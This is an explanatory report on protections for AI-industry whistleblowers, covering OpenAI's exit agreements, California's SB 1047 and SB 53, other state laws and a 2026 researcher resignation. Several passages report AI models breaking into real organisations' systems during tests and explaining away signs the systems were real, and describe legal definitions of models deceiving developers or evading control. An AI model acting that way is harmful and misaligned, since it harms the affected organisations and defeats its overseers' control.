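In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's contracts were themselves a violation. This made the complaint simpler than the 2021 complaints about Facebook, which depended on showing that Facebook had misled its investors.

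Under an SEC rule, no one may stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and showing that a company broke it does not require proving that AI is dangerous. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule by banning criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC, and by requiring employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements made employees give up the financial rewards that the law offers to people whose information leads to a penalty.

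OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy preserved the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing those terms addressed only part of the complaint, which also covered a requirement to ask for consent before talking to a regulator. The SEC does not normally confirm its investigations, so the complaint's visible effects were in Congress.

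The whistleblowers had sent their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who said the agreements appeared to have a chilling effect. On 1 August he wrote to Altman and asked for copies of OpenAI's current employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, had written ten days earlier to ask whether OpenAI would give up permanent non-disparagement agreements and keep its promise of computing power for safety research. Altman replied publicly that the company had cancelled those terms in May and would devote at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety across the whole company. The original promise had been made to a single team that no longer existed, and a company-wide commitment is much harder for an outsider to measure.

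### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, people who had left the industry testified before the subcommittee that had heard Altman sixteen months earlier. Richard Blumenthal chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Saunders; Helen Toner, one of the board members who had voted to dismiss Altman; Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led a team on AI ethics at Google until the company dismissed her in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

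Saunders gave the most specific new information. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers dismissed in April, had said that he warned the board about poor security and that this contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI disputed. The two accounts support each other to some extent, although both men had worked on the same team and neither published documents.

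Saunders also said that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, and that OpenAI's newest model, o1, was the first to show a step towards helping with biological weapons. OpenAI had disclosed a similar risk a few days before, when it published an assessment that found o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

Toner told senators that outsiders tended to treat talk of AGI as marketing, while many people in the leading companies saw AGI as a serious goal that they might reach within a few years. She asked for transparency rules, independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers, among other measures. Harris argued that the companies' voluntary commitments had failed.

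Senators from both parties were sympathetic, as they had been with Haugen. But Haugen had given them Facebook's own research, which they could read aloud to its executives. The witnesses of 2024 mostly offered recollections and judgement, so a senator who doubted them had nothing to check. Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for licensing AI companies a year earlier, but it did not become law, and Congress passed no safety statute in the few months left in its term. Grassley drew on the exit agreements when he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

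### What the companies changed

Companies changed their contracts faster than Congress changed the law. In July 2024, after an accusation on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Nanda confirmed he had signed such an agreement and had not been allowed to mention it. Anthropic said it had begun removing the terms and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

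That October Anthropic wrote a version of this into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. The policy also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. That autumn OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns, covering reports within the company and to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies it assessed, had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

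These changes go furthest towards meeting the first of the four principles. They only partly meet the second and third, because an anonymous hotline run by the employer falls short of a channel to an independent organisation, and a written promise doesn't show whether staff feel free to criticise. Neither company accepted the fourth principle. A company also decides for itself whether its policy covers a particular case. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how this difficulty returned when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

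### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar clause came to light in Britain almost two and a half years after OpenAI's apology. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She criticised Google even though she said that in principle she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life".

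The same day, Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit earlier that month for similar reasons. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had formally raised this within the company in September and that nothing had changed. Other staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984".

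The clause differed from OpenAI's. Kirsch had signed it while he worked at Google, and nobody has reported that Google threatened to take back earned equity or forbade staff to mention the clause. Liguori and Kirsch had also resigned over military contracts, whereas most of the OpenAI group worried about loss of control. But a ban on all criticism covers both concerns. Two current Google employees told the Washington Post that the clause could stop them from warning the public about AI's effects on humanity and democracy. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one of them argued that the public often has no other way of learning about potential harms.

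In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Google told Paul (2026) that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires to remove the part that continued after employment ended.

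The ban therefore still applies to new hires while they work at Google. Everyone else has the same contract as before, and only an executive's internal assurance that Google will not use it. Staff want Google to amend existing agreements because that would give them legal certainty, but Google did not say whether it would.

British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure. An employee would still have to work out whether her concern qualifies, and might have to argue the point against Google in court. One of the two who spoke to the Post doubted that the ban was enforceable but thought it would keep colleagues quiet anyway: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

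## California's veto of 2024 and its whistleblower law of 2025

When Saunders and Toner testified in Washington in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had yet to sign or veto a bill that would have protected AI whistleblowers in the state. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had written the bill, and the legislature had passed it at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, and its whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026.

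### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft, be able to shut them down completely, and publish a safety protocol. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

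If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

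The whistleblower section protected any employee who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Three months earlier, *A Right to Warn* had criticized the lack of protection for employees who report risks when no law has been broken. The section also covered corporate officers, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks.

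### Employees for the bill, employers against it

On 9 September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a public statement backing the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for them. Hinton, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders signed, as did Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names and cited the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them worked at companies opposing the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta).

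Thirty-seven people are a tiny share of those companies' staff, so the statement can't show what most employees thought. It also contained a warning but no disclosures.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill but described the decision as a "tough call", Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic had helped to amend the bill so that developers would face punishment only if their models harmed the public, but it neither supported nor opposed the amended version. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, urged a veto and pointed to Congress's own work on AI. That work had not produced a safety statute two years later.

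The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for itself and 13 other business groups, argued that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. It compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine. The comparison overstates the bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But the Chamber had a fair point about open models, which anyone can download and alter. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over versions that other people had modified with relatively little computing power, even though a company can't take back a model it has published.

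The Chamber also objected that cloud computing companies would have to collect information about their customers, that investment would leave California, and that the federal government was already acting. It said a threshold based on computing power was too broad and too narrow, because a cheaper model might be just as dangerous.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) took up this last argument in his veto message, writing that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

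But he accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science" and promised to work with experts on one.

Newsom's objection to regulating by size is hard to reconcile with the law he signed in 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His objection to strict standards is more consistent with that law, which mainly makes companies publish and follow their own safety plans, so a poorly chosen threshold does less harm.

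Neither Newsom, in his veto message, nor the Chamber, in its letter, criticised the whistleblower section. It failed because it was in the same bill as the shutdown requirement and the audits.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, the group stressed that insiders are important in exposing misconduct and recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

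Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began largely as a whistleblower bill. According to an early analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, its two main parts were protection for employees who reported a "critical risk" and a plan for a public computing cluster. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0. Wiener then expanded the bill to carry out the working group's recommendations on transparency.

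Even the expanded bill was far weaker than SB 1047, with no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The final law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, but it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

SB 53 became weaker still shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that Wiener made to satisfy opponents. The bill lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its whistleblower protection for contractors. The revenue above which a company counts as large rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. At least one change made the bill stronger. An earlier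 analysis by the same committee gave the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, while the final law counts death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Most of the changes to the whistleblower provisions came between 2 and 5 September 2025. Early drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Business opponents now objected strongly, although the Chamber's letter on SB 1047 had not commented on that bill's whistleblower section. When the Public Press asked who had requested the new wording, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office said it was unable to answer. His staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill.

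The concessions softened the main business groups' opposition but didn't end it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had told Newsom that SB 1047 was beyond fixing, said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. SB 53 passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its fullest protection to *covered employees*, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ...". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to injury or loss, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

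A covered employee may report two things. One is a violation of SB 53's own rules, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. The other is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The risk must be foreseeable, and it must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

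- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not cover risks from information that is already public in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government. This part of the law therefore does not help an employee who worries that the military will lawfully use a model to kill people.

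The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The press is not on the list. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't define "federal authority", so an employee who reported a catastrophic risk directly to a member of Congress could not be sure that SB 53 protected her. The attorney general may pass reports on to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh the danger to trade secrets and security.

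The law also forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. A developer could not use an agreement like OpenAI's old exit papers to keep a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, though the law would not prevent a ban on public criticism.

Large developers must provide a channel through which covered employees can raise these concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected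 from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that what she reports is true.

If a whistleblower sues her employer for punishing her, she has to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

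The Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, while a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. LawAI expects the threat of a lawsuit, with damages for the employee, to matter more than the fine for retaliation.

### Two colleagues with the same test result

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model can break into power companies' control systems on its own. An attack could plausibly cause several billion dollars in damage. The company decides to release the model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities sends the results to the attorney general, and the company fires her a week later.

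SB 53 very likely protects her because her job is to assess this kind of risk, the danger is a cyberattack without human oversight, and the damage would be above the threshold. She could use the timing of her dismissal as evidence that her report contributed to it, and the company would then have to show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Now suppose a colleague who designs the company's chat app finds the results in a shared folder and sends the attorney general the same file. He has no responsibility for safety risks, so SB 53 does not protect him for reporting the danger. He would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers every employee but only for reports of violations of the law. His job may then depend on what the company has said in public. If it announced that the model had no such abilities, it probably broke SB 53's ban on false statements, and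 any employee may report that. If it published the results honestly and followed its own framework, he may have nothing illegal to report, and the company could dismiss him.

A contractor hired to probe the model for weaknesses would be in a worse position than either of them, since both laws cover only employees. (LawAI thinks that a contractor who worked full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.)

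Even the researcher's protection depends on the kind of attack. If the model could only help a human hacker who was directing it, the risk would fall outside the law's definition, however large the damage. For this reason, the law would probably not protect the engineer in this report's first example, whose test showed that a model would help a user plan an attack on a power grid. It might also not protect an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The law is meant to cover events like a model escaping its test environment, but unless the company had also broken a rule, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

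### Is the protection an illusion?

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53's dense legal language "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". Part of its argument rests on a misreading. It reported that, except for predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only after somebody has been hurt, and a table in the article marks reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". But the requirement of actual harm is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report to the state. Employees may report a danger, and the law defines the underlying risk as foreseeable. Wiener was therefore right about the text of the statute when the Public Press asked him whether employees could report a concern before the harm occurred and he answered, "I think it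 would be before or after."

The article's claim that SB 53 offers less than SB 1047 on every measure is also slightly overstated. SB 1047's whistleblower section named only the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner as outside recipients of disclosures, while SB 53 adds federal authorities.

The other criticisms are stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had backed an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. That overstates what the employee has to prove, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it would. But the employee still has to estimate the number of casualties from something that has never happened, and risk their job on a court finding the estimate reasonable. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that a danger spread over many separate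 incidents might not either.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower wording as a compromise between public safety and the companies' trade secrets. If the law protected too many people, he said, more of them would use it unfairly. That concern is reasonable, since the burden of proof would give a disgruntled employee real leverage in a dispute over a dismissal. The worry about secrets is less persuasive, because SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the press and California's public records law exempts reports to the attorney general. Limiting who may receive a secret already deals with most of the problem, without also limiting which employees may report.

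Wiener called protecting reports about practices that may be legal "a very bold new step." It was new for California's AI companies, but other industries already had such protections. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, and that California protects patients and staff who report unsafe conditions in health care.

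How narrowly SB 53 applies will depend partly on the courts. LawAI thinks the law likely covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, possibly including everyone in information security, though a judge could limit coverage to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The law also helps employees outside the safety teams, because it gives companies new duties and anyone on staff can report a violation. Luskin (2025) argued that the law falls short on whistleblowers but credited it for requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

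A more serious problem may be that the law can protect employees for reporting a danger to an office that has no power to act on it. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much employees used the law in its first year, because their reports are confidential unless a dispute reaches court. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the reports received from covered employees. A low number of reports could mean that the companies were behaving well, that employees were afraid, or that few of them thought the law covered them.

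### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York protects AI employees more broadly than California does, through a general whistleblower law rather than one specific to AI. The law covers contractors and applies the same "substantial and specific danger" test as the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can meet this test. The app designer in the example above would have a much better case in New York. The state's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on this existing law to protect whistleblowers.

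In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, appealed to AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, explains that they can do so anonymously through her office's online portal. The appeal named no company or investigation, and workers in any job could respond if they had relevant inside knowledge. Once the RAISE Act is in force, James will be able to sue companies that break it. Until then she can use existing laws on data security, fraud and hacking. Like her counterpart in California, she may find it hard to act on reports of dangerous but legal practices.

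Illinois also had broader general whistleblower protection than California before it regulated AI. Its new rules for frontier developers require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Audits could help whistleblowers indirectly, because an auditor with access to a company's records might confirm what an employee has reported or find the same problem independently.

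Connecticut has chosen a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection. It resembles SB 53 as Wiener first wrote it. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that whistleblower protection is easier to pass when it is kept separate from safety rules, because opponents of audits or shutdown requirements have less reason to vote against it.

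### The White House and Utah's HB 286

In Utah, a bill with similar aims failed under pressure from Washington. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

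A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

The letter probably mattered, though the order of events doesn't prove that it killed the bill, and many state bills die without White House involvement. It went to a Republican leader in the chamber that had to act next, two months after Trump had signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funds over their AI laws. The White House has no formal role in passing a Utah law, but it may have acted as an extra veto point in this case. It also called the bill unfixable, which left Fiefia little room for the kind of bargain that had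 saved SB 53.

After opposing the White House, he beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in a primary on 23 June by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Voters may have had many reasons, so the result is weak evidence that they wanted his AI bill. The win gives him a seat in the chamber where the bill died, and he could introduce it there again in 2027. However, a bill pending in the US House would, in its original form, stop states from imposing most of the safety duties in his bill.

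## An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 and the response of Congress

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Congress already had several AI safety bills before it, including the one that would override much of Fiefia's.

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and a week before he resigned he switched from training models to studying how to make them safer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he kept his OpenAI equity but left Anthropic with none, because he stayed four months and its equity starts to vest after six. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up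 only equity he had not yet earned. It may still have been worth a lot, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reportedly approach $2 trillion.

### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal and posted a thread on X, which Queally (2026) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

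In his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was optimistic that US companies could agree to slow down, but he thought preventing a global race might take a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Within a day, researchers still at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad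 could come in the next few years and that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent unless governments regulated more strongly or the companies slowed down together.

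None of them said existing products were about to kill anyone. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, and Coxon told interviewers much the same.

### Forecasts and facts

These warnings disclosed very little. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate of the probability of an unprecedented event, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero. Estimates near 10 percent had also appeared before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cited a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced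 systems. Hubinger's claim is stronger because he confined it to the next ten years.

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan comes closest to a disclosure, because he runs the work it concerns. A staff survey could check Marks's remark about senior employees, but he did not cite one, and he said he was posting in a personal capacity. Coxon did not name the executives who were privately afraid.

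Coxon had no specific misconduct to report, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. Yet his post said that neither company was acting responsibly. He seems to have meant that joining the race at all was irresponsible, since he had told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

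The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would therefore have given him little to rely on.

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof and expected "terrible policy" to follow. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agreed that he should have supplied emails or examples, and complained that he did not say what anyone should do. The complaint about evidence is fair, but the other is overstated, since Coxon's thread raised both agreements between companies and a temporary ban. He also suggested to WIRED that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by agreeing on limits to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build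 their successors.

The new facts that week came from the companies. On 9 September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It had found the fourth only in August, while reviewing old transcripts. Anthropic also partly withdrew its earlier explanation that the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. It now found that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and continued despite the possibility of harm. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. These disclosures drew far less attention than Coxon's thread, although legislators could have asked precise questions about any of them.

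Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to Coxon's resignation, and neither later denied the substance of what he said. Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI as well as the benefits. It favoured legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate on the development and release of powerful models. OpenAI called on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements. Critics saw this as consistent with the theory that the two market leaders exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite rules that suit them. Coxon had less reason than most to exaggerate because he held no shares in Anthropic when he left, but the theory could still apply to the companies.

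### Why this warning spread

By the afternoon of 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million views in two days.

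A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure is probably too high. Still, the gap between Coxon's and Sharma's view counts is far too large for double counting to explain.

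All the proposed explanations are conjecture, because nobody can test how September would have gone without one of its events. Some fit the timing better than others.

The July incidents fit it well. Forlini thought the break-in at Hugging Face had given people a tangible example of an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Sharma warned five months before the break-in and Leike two years before, so neither could point to such an example.

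Open support from colleagues also set this case apart. In 2024, exit papers had kept most former OpenAI employees quiet, and the four people still working there who signed the letter on a right to warn did so anonymously. In Coxon's case, the head of alignment science at his former employer said publicly that he was correct. That made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled junior employee who had lasted four months. This support may well explain why the story lasted, though not why the post spread so quickly in its first hours.

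Seniority and numbers do not seem to have been enough to move Congress. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Congress reacted much less to the letter than to Coxon, even though the letter had more people and more authority behind it, made a more practical request, and came after the Hugging Face break-in. A resignation may simply make a better story than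 a petition, and "could kill us all" is easier to repeat than a request for pacing tools. The letter may still have contributed to what followed, since it had shown Hubinger and Marks that their own chief executive was willing to sign something similar.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres, which grew into majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both courted the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to share an accusation against them. But resentment over electricity bills is very different from fear of extinction, and Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, benefited little from the shift.

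The last explanation is largely luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term *availability cascade* for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A post that gets enough attention early, perhaps because of an algorithm or one well-followed account, can set off such a cascade even if an almost identical post did not. Lichtenberg notes that true and false claims can spread this way equally well. If he is right, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

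Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, four days after the resignation and too late to explain the initial spread. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, and Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators. After that, politicians who dismissed the alarm had to disagree with the heads of three leading AI companies as well as a departing researcher.

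### The first week in Congress

Congress responded more widely than it had to any earlier warning by AI insiders. On 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI the same day to demand details of the Hugging Face incident. Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department and its AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell" and, on a daytime television programme, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Democrats who rarely took a leading part in AI debates joined in, including Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that funds federal agencies, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

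Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. They disagreed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill on shutting AI systems down. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

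On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said. His party controlled neither chamber, so he could not schedule a vote.

That week, on 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law the first state rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The timing was a coincidence, since the legislature must have passed the bill before Coxon resigned.

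### The refusals of Trump and Johnson

House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on CNN on 13 September that if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. He said lawmakers should not panic, should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, and should meet with the leading AI executives, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

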